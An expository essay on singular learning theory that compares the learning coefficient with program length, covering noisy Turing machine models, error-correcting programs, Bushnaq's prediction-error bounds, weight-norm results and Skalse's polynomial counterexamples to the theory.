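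The bound implies that λ is low when a short program exists, but a low λ does not imply that one exists, because a long program may contain many entries in which errors have little effect. Clift and colleagues describe λ as more refined than program length, since it depends on how a program uses each symbol and state as well as on how many it uses.

The factor M + N also shows that λ measures something other than program length. An entry with k possible values takes log₂ k bits in an ordinary code, however much data there is. In the noisy space it can add as much as ((k − 1)/2) log n nats to the free energy, because fitting the data requires each of k − 1 error probabilities to be close to zero. Adding symbols increases this term even if the program never uses them. For a program with six instructions, the bound on λ is 15 in a space with three symbols and two states, and 60 in a space with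 ten of each.

### Detecting an A

The main worked example is detectA, a problem in which the machine should accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. The machine has three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (accept and reject), which gives six instructions and 30 parameters. A regular model of this size would have λ = 15.

The theorem does not improve on the bound of 15. A correct program needs both states, and it has to read a blank to find the end of a string without an A, so c = 6. Clift and colleagues exhibit a 14-dimensional set of perfect solutions, which leaves 16 constrained directions and gives the tighter bound λ ≤ 8.

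A larger set gives an even smaller upper bound on λ. One program moves right until it finds an A and then accepts permanently. The three instructions for the accept state must keep the machine in that state, which constrains one parameter each. The instruction for reading an A in the reject state must switch to accept, which constrains one more. The two instructions for reading a B or a blank in the reject state must keep the state and move right, which constrains three parameters each. This constrains 10 parameters in total and leaves the other 20 free, so λ is at most 10/2 = 5 for any number of steps.

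Clift and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling. They drew parameters from a posterior that divides the log-likelihood by a temperature T. Watanabe proved that the average of n times the training loss then rises with T at a slope of about λ, so the group fitted a line through the averages at five temperatures. They used four data sets of 200 strings, with lengths from four up to a maximum that they varied. The table gives the means and standard deviations.

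| Longest string | T near log 500 | T near log 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.1 ± 3.5 | 6.5 ± 2.1 |
| 8 | 4.6 ± 1.2 | 4.4 ± 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.3 ± 2.4 | 4.0 ± 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 3.4 ± 1.0 |

All the estimates are far below 15, but Clift and colleagues acknowledge that they are rough. The experiments used the model without the coin toss, for which the two upper bounds are 16 and 10 rather than 8 and 5, so they can't closely test the bound of 8.

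I also doubt that all the samples came from the neighbourhood of correct programs. Random strings of four to ten letters rarely lack an A, so only three or four of the 200 examples should be rejected. A temperature of log 500, about 6.2, makes the posterior as broad as one from 32 examples. At that temperature, a code that ignores its input and accepts 98% of the time fits only about 3 nats worse than a perfect program. Clift and colleagues warn of such "siren minima", wrong codes whose low λ outweighs their worse fit at small n. Longer strings should be rejected even less often, which would help to explain why the estimates fall.

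The same doubt applies to their second problem, parityCheck, where the machine should accept strings with equal numbers of As and Bs. A known solution crosses out one A and one B at a time, using four symbols and six states. The space has 240 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 120, but the estimates range from 3.9 to 4.4. With 100 examples and T = log 300, a code that ignores its input and usually rejects incurs a penalty of about 8 nats. An estimate near 4 may describe that code better than it does the crossing-out program.

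### Counting the errors that matter

Murfet and Troiani derive the shape of H from the program itself, without sampling. The universal machine reads each entry a fixed number of times in t steps. An error syndrome lists which reads go wrong and what wrong value each one returns. The probability of a wrong output is the sum of the probabilities of all syndromes that lead to a wrong output.

When errors are rare, syndromes with a single error matter most. For each possible error k, such as reading "reject" where the program has "accept", let wₖ be its probability. The influence function gₖ(x) is the number of reads at which this error, occurring alone, makes the output on x wrong. To leading order, p(wrong | x, w) is therefore the sum of gₖ(x)wₖ over all k. Squaring and averaging gives the second derivatives of H at the program:

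∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2·E[ gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x) ].

The rank of this matrix, the Hessian, is the number of linearly independent influence functions. The Hessian has full rank only if every possible error has its own pattern of effects across the inputs. Higher derivatives depend in the same way on syndromes with several errors.

Murfet and Troiani work through a detectA program that starts in the reject state, moves right past each B, switches to accept at the first A, and then stops moving. At a blank it stays in the reject state. They run it for two steps on the six strings of length one or two. Of the 30 possible errors, 24 can't change any output on their own. The table gives the influence functions of the other six.

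| Instruction | Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank, reject | switches to accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, reject | stays in reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, accept | switches to reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, reject | switches to accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, reject | doesn't move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, reject | moves left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

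The second row shows how the machine can recover from an error. On the input A, the program should switch to accept in its first step. Suppose that in the second step the universal machine misreads the new state as "reject" while comparing it with the instruction for A in the reject state. It finds a false match, but that instruction also leads to accept. It then reaches the instruction for A in the accept state, reads the state correctly, and matches again, so the output is still "accept". On BA the same error does harm, because the program reads the A in its last step and has no later step to recover.

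The table also shows part of the program's control flow. The error in the third row matters only for strings that begin with A, and the other five matter only for strings that begin with B. The product of the third influence function with any of the others is therefore zero on every input, so the corresponding second derivatives are also zero. Murfet and Troiani show that separate branches of a program always produce zero blocks of this kind.

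The last two rows are multiples of the second, so the Hessian has rank 4. The six error probabilities contribute 3 to λ, not the 4/2 = 2 that the rank alone would give. The two extra flat directions raise one error probability while lowering another below zero, which is impossible at a corner of the space. Within the allowed region the harmful effects can only add up, so each of the six error probabilities must be below about √ε and each adds 1/2 to λ.

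The remaining 24 errors add 1 in total to the learning coefficient. Two of them switch from accept to reject, one at a blank and the other at a B. If these two are also rare, no combination of the other 22 can produce a wrong output in two steps, so the 24 add at most 2 × 1/2 = 1. They also add at least 1, because each of the two can contribute to a wrong output in combination with other errors. The learning coefficient of this program is therefore exactly 4 for these inputs and two steps.

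Clift and colleagues found a second detectA program by sampling. It erases what it reads and moves left after finding an A. By the same count, its learning coefficient is also 4, so λ doesn't distinguish these two different algorithms.

### Error correction, and why simple is not the same as short

Other pairs of programs do have different coefficients. Suppose that only one entry can go wrong, that it has one possible wrong value with probability w, and that the universal machine reads it r times. If A_b(x) counts the syndromes with b errors that make the output on x wrong, then

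p(wrong | x, w) = Σ_b A_b(x) · w^b · (1 − w)^(r−b).

Call the program robust to s errors if no syndrome with s or fewer errors changes the output on any input. All terms up to b = s are then zero, so p(wrong) is at most a constant times w^(s+1), and H is at most a constant times w^(2s+2). The condition H ≤ ε holds for all w up to a constant times ε^(1/(2s+2)). The entry therefore costs at most

1/(2(s + 1)),

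which is 1/2 with no robustness, 1/4 with robustness to one error and 1/6 with robustness to two. A cruder count, which uses only the fact that H has no terms up to order s + 1, gives a cost of at most 1/(s + 2). That is already below 1/2 for any s above zero.

Murfet and Troiani prove a version for many errors at once. If only a chosen set of d′ errors can occur, and the program corrects every combination of up to s of them, the learning coefficient of this restricted model is at most d′/(2(s + 1)). For the 24 harmless errors in the detectA program, d′ = 24 and s = 1, so the bound is 6. The direct count gives a learning coefficient of 1, so the bound can be very loose.

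The restriction to chosen errors is necessary because no program with at least two possible states can be robust to every single error. A misread state in the last step changes the output, and no later step can correct it.

Suppose two programs compute the same function. The first uses an entry once, so p(wrong) = w and the entry adds 1/2 to λ. The second reads the same entry three times and takes a majority vote, so p(wrong) = 3w² − 2w³ and the entry adds 1/4 to λ. Both programs are correct, so they have the same loss on every data set. The posterior odds between their neighbourhoods then depend on λ, and they shift towards the second program in proportion to n^(1/4), if we ignore what the voting instructions add to λ.

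Error-correcting instructions can make a program longer but simpler, in the sense that its learning coefficient λ is lower. For example, a program with 100 possible errors, each of which can spoil the output on its own, has λ = 50. Suppose we add instructions that run it three times and take a vote, and that these introduce 20 new possible errors that the vote can't correct. If the vote corrects any single error in the original part, the new λ is at most 100/4 + 20/2 = 35. The posterior odds of the longer program against the shorter one then grow at least as fast as n^15. A learner with a Solomonoff prior considers only exact programs, so it would favour the shorter one by a fixed factor, regardless of the amount of data.

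Such a program is much harder to build than to describe. The calculation assumes that an error in one run can't damage the other two. On a Turing machine, a single wrong direction or state can send the head across the tape, where it may overwrite the input or the earlier votes. Murfet and Troiani point out that majority voting may help if the voting mechanism is protected from errors, and that allowing errors in that mechanism is a further problem. They don't give a complete program in which adding error correction lowers λ.

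Rereading one copy of an entry lowers λ, but storing more copies raises it. If a program stores three separate copies and takes a majority vote, at least two must be wrong to produce a wrong output. The condition H ≤ ε then limits the product of each pair of error probabilities to about √ε. In the largest part of the allowed region, all three probabilities are below about ε^(1/4), so the copies together contribute 3/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 for a single unprotected copy.

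### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior favours programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*", a view they call structural Bayesianism. The posterior can favour one algorithm over another even when both compute the same function, because it weighs a whole neighbourhood of each program, and that neighbourhood depends on how the program works internally.

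The first half of this follows from the free energy formula once the model includes the noisy programs. I am less sure about "properly". The posterior favours programs that tolerate the particular errors in the model, and whether these programs are better in any other sense depends on whether the errors are realistic. Murfet and Troiani justify the errors by arguing that any physical execution of a program has some chance of a read error. They also concede that a program's internal structure has no general definition to compare the geometry with, so their evidence consists of examples.

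### The choice of universal machine

Murfet and Troiani know of no counterpart for λ to the invariance theorem and consider it unclear what one could hope to prove. They describe a universal machine that recognises part of a particular program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Errors in that part then have no effect, so the geometry no longer reflects its structure.

Clift and colleagues suggest that an engineer could choose the universal machine to lower λ and make learning more reliable. Adding built-in subroutines to the machine amounts to giving the learner a higher-level programming language. The earlier reparametrised models allow a simpler version of the same choice.

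Even the order of the instructions matters. In the detectA program, the error "doesn't move" spoils the output on BA at two reads. One of them causes a false match with the instruction for B, which comes after the instruction for A in the list and overwrites its correct result. If we reverse the list, the correct result comes last and only one harmful read remains. This changes an influence function, although the program is the same and λ is still 4 in this case.

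The choice to sample an entry afresh at each read matters more, because rereading lowers the entry's contribution to the learning coefficient only if the draws are independent. Suppose instead that the universal machine draws each entry once, before it starts, and uses that value throughout, which is the ordinary way to represent uncertainty about a fixed program. The three reads in the majority vote then always agree, so p(wrong) = w and the entry contributes 1/2 again. More generally, p(wrong) is then linear in each error probability, so an entry with one possible wrong value, taken alone, contributes either 1/2 or nothing.

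Clift and colleagues chose independent draws partly because the ordinary treatment requires joint distributions over the whole machine, which take a lot of computation. The other reason comes from linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. In that system, the derivative of a program replaces one copy of an input at a time, which corresponds to one faulty read. Murfet and Troiani claim to have built one map from programs to singularities that preserves structure, but they accept that other encodings are possible and could change the geometry.

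The value of λ can also depend on the time limit t, however large t is, because a correct program may halt early on every input while a run with errors in it may never halt. Murfet and Troiani call fixing t a limitation of their work. They leave open whether programs that do not reliably halt have exponentially small posterior weight, which would make the limitation matter less.

### From Turing machines to neural networks

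A changed weight in a neural network stays changed for the whole computation, even if the network applies the same weights at every position in a text. In this respect a network resembles the version in which the machine draws each entry only once, where rereading an entry gives no protection.

A network's weights, however, are continuous, so a small change in them can affect its outputs at first order, second order or any higher order. The earlier model f(x) = w₁w₂²x has a solution with an LLC of 1/4 without any random draws. A network could have a low LLC in the same way if one part compensated for small changes in another. Researchers have found transformers in which some components take over when others are switched off, but this doesn't show that training makes such arrangements more likely.

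Murfet and Troiani hypothesize that their results extend to neural networks. Their theorems concern a Bayesian learner and a space built around one universal machine, but the space of network weights is not built around such a machine. *From SLT to AIT* takes a different approach by bounding the error of Bayesian learning on neural networks that can emulate programs.

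## Theory linking neural networks to Solomonoff induction

A fixed-length code picked uniformly at random is more likely to run a given short program than a given long one, even if nobody builds in that bias. If every code has 20 bits, and a machine reads each code from the left and stops when the program ends, a 5-bit program leaves 15 bits unread, so 2^15 = 32,768 codes run it. A 12-bit program leaves 8 bits unread, so only 2^8 = 256 codes run it. The shorter program is therefore 128 times as likely to run as the longer one.

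This padding argument works for any code length. A K-bit program that fits within the code length accounts for a fraction 2^(−K) of the codes, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. A uniform prior over long codes therefore weights programs as the Solomonoff prior does, up to the length limit. The upper bound on λ for noisy Turing machines relies on a similar fact about unused instructions.

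### What a network needs

Weights can serve as code bits, and weights that can take any value serve as the padding. The padding argument requires some of the network's weights to act as an interpreter and others to store the program. The interpreter must reduce the prior probability by the same factor for every program. If the program is short, the unused storage weights must not affect the output, whatever their values. Storing a bit must also constrain the weights only slightly, because if each bit fixes several weights, the prior probability falls by much more than half with every bit.

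Bushnaq (2025), in *Proof idea*, sketched how a transformer could meet these conditions. The transformer feeds its outputs back in as inputs, as a language model does when it writes text, so it can compute for many steps. Large negative biases switch off the storage neurons that a program doesn't need. In the comments, Bushnaq wrote that storing each bit of a program takes 9/2 + 5d/2 parameters, where d is the number of values that the transformer passes from layer to layer at each position. With d = 100 and 8-bit parameters, that is 2,036 bits of parameters per bit of program, so the guaranteed prior weight of a program falls by a factor of 2^2,036, rather than 2, with each extra bit. Bushnaq thought it should be possible to reduce the storage requirement to one parameter per bit, but had no proof.

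### A bound on total prediction error

In September 2025 Bushnaq published *From SLT to AIT*, which derives an error bound for any model with continuous parameters, whether or not it can run programs. A Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a cube of weights. It predicts a series of yes-or-no labels and sees each correct label before predicting the next. Let w\* be any fixed setting of the weights and ε any tolerance. Over N examples, with losses in bits,

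total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w\* + C(w\*, ε) + Nε.

The term C(w\*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of weights in the cube whose predictions match those of w\*. Predictions match if their log₂ probabilities differ by at most ε for both labels on every possible input.

The proof starts from the learner's total loss, which is −log₂ of the marginal likelihood of the labels, meaning their likelihood averaged over all weights in the cube. Leaving out the contribution from weights outside the matching region can only lower this average, because probabilities are never negative. Inside the region, each label has at least 2^(−ε) times its probability under w\*, so all N labels together have at least 2^(−Nε) times their joint probability under w\*. Multiplying this lower limit by the region's share of the cube and taking −log₂ gives the bound.

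If one weight setting in 2^1,000 matches w\* to within 0.0001 bits, the learner's total loss over a million examples exceeds that of w\* by at most 1,100 bits, or about 0.001 bits per example. The bound also covers models that can only approximate the truth, because w\* need not reproduce it. Bushnaq proves a corresponding bound for a learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory. In that bound, program length replaces C and no ε is needed.

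Because the matching region covers every possible input, the inputs can depend on one another and their distribution can change halfway, for example from outdoor to indoor photographs. The usual theorems of singular learning theory do not cover such a change, because they concern error averaged over one fixed distribution.

However, the guarantee applies to a learner that keeps updating after the change. All 1,100 bits of extra loss may fall on the first few indoor photographs. A learner that stops updating before the change could repeat the same mistakes indefinitely, so the bound gives little assurance about a trained network with frozen weights.

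### Where the learning coefficient enters

λ is defined using V(ε), the volume of the set of weights whose average loss is within ε of the best. C(w\*, ε) is defined using a smaller region, because the weights in it must agree with w\* on every input. So when w\* reproduces the truth, C is at least −log₂ V(ε). Bushnaq guesses that C would usually be smaller, which appears to be a slip.

*From SLT to AIT* leaves open whether C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some number λ′ analogous to the learning coefficient λ. The two numbers can differ. For example, consider a coin-flip model whose only parameter is the probability of heads, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. If the true probability is 1/2, the parameters that match it to within ε fill an interval of length about 0.69ε, so λ′ = 1. But the loss grows with the square of the error in the parameter, so λ = 1/2.

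This makes the bound about twice as large as necessary. For a million tosses, the best choice of ε gives a bound of 21.4 bits on the learner's expected extra loss, while the exact value is 8.9 bits. The proof counts the largest permitted mismatch for every example, although small errors in both directions mostly cancel on average.

### From large regions to short programs

The bound concerns program length only if short programs correspond to large regions of weights. The February sketch was meant to show that Bayesian learning on suitable networks is a form of Solomonoff induction with limited resources. The September post states this equivalence only as two conjectures.

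The first conjecture is that a learner that averages over programs does about as well as one that averages over a network's weights. Its extra loss would be the length of a program that describes the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to hold because a computer can simulate a network to any finite precision.

The second conjecture is the converse, that a network learner does about as well as any program that fits within the network's limits. Bushnaq thinks this is false for arbitrary models. A family of polynomials satisfies every assumption of the error bound, but there is little reason to think a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs. The conjecture might hold for recurrent networks, or for transformers that write out intermediate steps. Even for these, Bushnaq has not been able to stop unused weights from interfering without increasing the storage needed.

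Daniel Murfet raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Proof idea*. In Solomonoff induction, program length usually enters through the choice of prior. In a continuous model, the prior affects only a constant term of the free energy, while the leading term is λ log n, so a link between λ and program length needs its own argument. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over weights provides this link, because every bit of program the network doesn't have to store leaves some weights free.

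Murfet found this reasonable but pointed out that it gives only an upper bound on λ, as the Turing machine theorem does. Bushnaq agreed, since a network may have a simpler way to make the same predictions than simulating a machine.

### Weight norm and program length

Other theorems relate program length to the size of the weights instead of the volume around them. Engineers often train with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Musat (2026) proves in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one kind of network, Kolmogorov complexity almost determines the smallest possible value of this sum.

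The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each one comes from a fixed finite set. If δ is the size of the smallest nonzero weight and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, the smallest sum of squares among all networks that output the string is approximately

δ² · K / log₂ K.

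The ratio of the two sides tends to one as K grows. The same holds for computable functions, and for other powers of the weights with the matching power of δ.

The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight's position carries more information than its value. The weight has only a few possible values but many possible positions, and specifying its position takes about log₂ K bits. Storing K bits therefore takes about K/log₂ K nonzero weights. To show that fewer are not enough, Musat turns a list of the weights' positions and values into a program that outputs the string. To show that about this many are enough, Musat stores the shortest program as a pattern of nonzero entries in a matrix, then adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and an interpreter that runs the program.

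The overhead disappears slowly and is still large for a program of a million bits. The formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights for such a program. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, however, the pattern needs about 375,000 nonzero entries and the reading circuit needs at most 28,000 more, not counting the interpreter.

The theorem requires finite precision. Without it, a single real-valued weight between 0 and 1 could hold an infinite string in its digits, so a network with a small norm could have unlimited complexity.

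A small norm is also different from a large volume. In the padding argument, unused weights can take any value, while minimising the norm sets them to zero. An earlier version of Musat's paper claimed that weight decay, interpreted as a Gaussian prior over weights, matches the Solomonoff prior up to a polynomial factor. The November 2026 revision reports negative results instead.

Musat considers ever-larger networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare, and if it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. A prior that falls exponentially with the smallest norm needed to compute each function also fails, because the number of functions grows so fast with the norm that the prior sums to infinity. Musat leaves open whether the networks with a growing number of nonzero weights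 could still give a sensible prior over programs. The theorem also describes only the best possible weights, not whether training finds them.

### Codes designed to match program length

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and colleagues choose a prior over weights so that code length matches program length. They use transformer encoders, which read a whole input and output a label. The number of layers grows in proportion to a time limit, and the context length grows in proportion to a memory limit. Tokens placed before the input hold a program, and the remaining weights interpret it.

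In the first version, the prior assigns a probability of 2^(−K) to the weights that encode a K-bit program, and zero to all weights that encode no program. This version is universal by design but useless for ordinary training. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a second version that is usable with gradient descent, in which the prior for each group of weights is a mixture of Gaussian distributions. They compute the description length of the weights with the bits-back method, so the unused part of the program storage can keep its prior distribution and add nothing to it, as in the padding argument. The total is K bits plus a constant that does not depend on the time or memory limit.

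This result requires all layers to share weights. Shaw and colleagues also work out the description length under more common ways to compress a transformer. If the weights are rounded to a few values, the layers share weights, and the program storage is cut to the right length, the description length is at most K + log₂ S bits plus a constant, where S is the memory limit. Without rounding, it becomes a larger multiple of K. If the storage also keeps its full length, the description length grows in proportion to S, and if each layer has its own weights, it grows with the time limit as well. If the program is stored in the fully connected layers instead of the extra tokens, the description length grows with the square of K.

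Shaw and colleagues tested the Gaussian-mixture code on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. They trained transformers from random weights and compared them with one whose starting weights they had set by hand to carry out a simple algorithm. All the networks classified every training sequence correctly.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy outside the training lengths |
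|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The simple algorithm scores far better on the objective, and its weights take less than a thousandth as many bits, but training from random weights did not find it. In a smaller test, Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure to the learned prior, which collapsed to a single peak. The short code needs a prior with several narrow peaks around which the weights can cluster.

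### Learning from data that a program generated

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) study feedforward ReLU networks, which have no loops. The data come from "simple neural programs", written in a small language with whole-number variables, basic arithmetic, comparisons, conditional assignments and for-loops. For every such program and every N, they construct a network that matches the program's output on every input up to N.

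A loop that runs a million times becomes a million copies of the same block of weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono keep the description short with a code that writes a repeated block once, followed by the number of repetitions. If the program has L statements and V variables, and no value exceeds B, the network's description length is at most a constant times

L³V² ln B.

The learner then picks the network with the shortest description among those that fit all n examples. This network's probability of error on a new example is at most a constant times L³V² ln B / n. The bound holds because only about 2^s networks have descriptions of s bits, and each one with a high error rate is exponentially unlikely to fit all the examples by luck.

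The main example is a program that checks whether a number is prime by trying all possible products. For inputs up to N and n training examples, the error bound is proportional to (ln N)/n. About one number in ln N is prime, so a learner that always answers "not prime" has an error rate of only about 1/ln N. The bound improves on this only when n is much larger than (ln N)².

The omitted constants are large. Chatterjee and Sudijono's prime-checking program has seven statements and seven variables, so L³V² is about 17,000, and its products can be as large as N². For inputs up to a billion, even with a leading constant of one, it takes about 14 million examples before the bound guarantees a lower error than always answering "not prime". The full program is longer still, because the language has no single statement for multiplying two variables.

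The learner in this theorem searches over all networks for the shortest description, which SGD does not do. Its code also needs very few extra bits for repeated weights, unlike the code implied by a prior that draws each weight independently.

### Programs or circuits

A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which combines a few inputs into one output, and a signal passes through it once. A feedforward network has the same form, so Bushnaq expects in *Proof idea* that λ is related to circuit size for feedforward networks, and to program length only for networks that can run for many steps.

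A small circuit always has a short program, because a list of 1,000 gates and their connections takes only about 24,000 bits. But a function with a short program can need a large circuit, because the program may run for too long to fit in a small one. For example, some functions of 30 yes-or-no inputs have no circuit with 30 million gates or fewer, because there are more functions than circuits of that size. A short program can still find the first of these functions, in alphabetical order of their output tables, by trying all the circuits up to that size.

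If a feedforward network must unroll a program, it needs separate weights for every step. Checking one number near 1,000 with the prime-checking program takes about a million passes through the inner loop. If each pass needs 100 bits of precision in its weights, the unrolled network costs 100 million bits under an independent prior. A code that recognises the repetition needs 100 bits for one copy and about 20 more for the count. (Better algorithms for detecting primes have much smaller circuits.)

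Results on volume and norm for feedforward networks fit the comparison with circuits. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites a theorem by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that functions computable by a much narrower network take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter space. Small feedforward networks can in turn encode small circuits. The paper also cites Arthur Jacot's result that, under certain assumptions, a norm of a residual network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function.

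Networks that reuse their weights are more like programs. A looped transformer can run for a million steps without a million sets of weights, and so can a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. But during ordinary pretraining, a transformer predicts each word using a fixed number of layers, so circuit size is a more natural measure of that prediction's complexity. Even a network that can loop runs for a limited number of steps in practice, so it is fairer to compare it with programs that finish within that limit.

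### Deep learning as a search for programs

Many researchers who study how trained networks work internally hypothesize more broadly that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. They use "program" to mean a computation built from small parts, each of which uses only a few inputs. The hypothesis covers how a network computes as well as which function it computes, so a table of sums and a general procedure for addition count as different programs even when they give the same answers.

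The local learning coefficient can reflect such differences, but no one has yet defined "program" for continuous weights. Weights can change smoothly from implementing one algorithm to implementing another, with no clear point at which the algorithm changes. Degeneracy may be a starting point for a definition, because inactive units let a network's effective size vary across parameter space.

The hypothesis also doesn't explain how training would find short programs. Known computable versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time, while SGD follows the local slope of the loss and often finds a good solution quickly. Nobody has shown how program length could affect this process.

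Ebtekar and colleagues give a reason to want a learner that behaves like Solomonoff induction. They let the universal machine consult a store of existing information, such as the contents of the internet, so that a short command can retrieve a long program. They prove that another predictor's total loss can be lower than this learner's by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that is in the predictor's code but not in the store, and that no small program can create such information.

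This theorem makes Solomonoff induction a useful standard, but it doesn't show that networks approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss networks that other researchers trained to imitate Solomonoff induction on data from random programs. These networks generalise well, but the training data alone cannot explain this, because many functions fit the same data and disagree on other inputs. The networks must have had a helpful bias before training. It is still unknown whether that bias favours all short programs or only those with small circuits.

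## Counterexamples: when a low learning coefficient does not mean a simple function

The proven links between λ and program length run in one direction, so a low λ does not guarantee a short program. Joar Skalse's November 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* made this gap central to a general objection to the theory.

### Skalse's argument

Many functions fit a small training set, and most of them predict badly on new inputs. To explain why a learner generalises, we have to explain its inductive bias, meaning which of these functions it tends to pick. For a Bayesian learner with parameters, the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map determine this bias. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map. They show that regions with a low λ come to dominate the posterior, but which functions occupy those regions depends on the map, which the theory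 takes as given. The theorems apply to learners that generalise badly as well as to those that generalise well, so they can't explain why neural networks generalise well.

Skalse also objects to relying on the limit of infinite data. Classical learning theory already guarantees that a model of limited capacity which minimises its training error will eventually find nearly the best function it can express. The puzzle concerns small data sets. A network with 500,000 parameters generalises well from 50,000 images of digits, whereas Skalse expects a polynomial of degree 500,000 to do very poorly on 50,000 points. (One commenter replied that polynomial regression can also improve as the degree rises past the point where it fits the data exactly, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

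### The polynomial example

Skalse's counterexample is a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

In one counterexample, a model can represent any polynomial of degree four or less. Its training set is the single point (1, 1), which 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. The constant 1 looks like the most sensible guess, but according to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged.

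An exact calculation gives a weaker result. If the input is always 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five terms, and λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the inputs instead vary enough to determine all five coefficients, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves that K and this sum then have the same λ. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so their contributions to λ add. Each contributes 1/2, whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. All five also have ten free directions at a typical solution.

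The functions differ in their multiplicity m. The constant function needs θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ = 1, and the settings that satisfy this form smooth surfaces. The function x⁴ needs the same product to be 0, and the settings that satisfy this form five sheets that cross, which adds 4 to m. The last column of the table compares prior volumes when every parameter is uniform on [−2, 2] and every coefficient must be within 0.1 of its target.

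| Function | λ | m | Volume relative to the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 17 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 5.0 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 2.4 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1 |

The model therefore favours x⁴, and Skalse's conclusion holds without the claim about λ. At a tolerance of 0.01 the ratio rises from 17 to about 51. The volumes matter more here than λ and m, because when a single data point is consistent with all five functions, the posterior divides its weight among them roughly by prior volume. The values of λ and m in the table describe five separate learning problems, each with enough data to identify the true function.

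The comments quote an earlier version of the formula with the powers in the opposite order, so that θ₁ is the constant term. Under that map, the constant 1 has m = 11 and a volume 17 times that of x⁴. The two maps produce the same set of polynomials but reverse the ranking.

A small change makes λ itself differ. Let f(x) = a·x⁴ + b⁵, with inputs that determine both coefficients. If the true function is x⁴, the loss near the solution behaves like (a − 1)² + b¹⁰, so λ = 1/2 + 1/10 = 3/5. If the true function is the constant 1, small changes in b change b⁵ proportionally, so the loss is quadratic in both directions and λ = 1. With 10,000 examples, the leading term of the penalty is 3.7 nats smaller for x⁴ than for the constant.

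### One line of algebra

An even smaller model shows the mechanism. Take y = ux + noise with a true slope of zero and u uniform on [−1, 1], so that K is proportional to u² and λ = 1/2. Now write u = w^k for an odd number k and make the prior uniform in w:

K ∝ w^(2k), so V(ε) ∝ ε^(1/(2k)), so λ = 1/(2k).

The model still contains every slope from −1 to 1. For k = 5, λ at zero slope falls from 1/2 to 1/10. If parameters count as nearly correct when the squared slope is below one millionth, they fill 25% of the range of w, compared with 0.1% of the range of u. At every other slope, λ remains 1/2 because w^k has a nonzero derivative there. Setting u = s + w^k, and adjusting the range of w to keep the same slopes in the model, lowers λ at slope s instead of at zero.

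Keeping the old prior would restore λ = 1/2. A uniform distribution over u becomes a density over w proportional to |w|^(k−1), which is zero at w = 0, and the earlier rule for powers of a coordinate then gives λ = k/(2k) = 1/2. V(ε) doesn't change because the same slopes have the same prior probability in either coordinate. Jeffreys' prior carries over in this way automatically, so it also gives λ = 1/2 here.

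This is consistent with the invariance of the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau and colleagues prove for changes of variable that are smooth in both directions. That condition excludes w^k, whose inverse has infinite slope at zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the invariance to maps that smoothly merge redundant parameters, provided that the new density at each point is the sum of the old prior over all the parameters merged into it.

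Like the earlier product model abx, the learner with w^k is equivalent to an ordinary linear model whose prior density on slopes is infinite at zero. Engineers' choice of architecture and weight distribution implies this prior, although they never write it down.

### Replies from defenders of the theory

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ does take the map into account, since it is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the map together. The polynomial example works only because λ depends on the map. Foré is right, and this refutes Skalse's statement that the theory "abstracts away" from the map and the prior. A narrower version of Skalse's objection still holds. Anyone who knows the map can in principle work out λ for each function, but there is no general theorem that functions with a low λ are simple.

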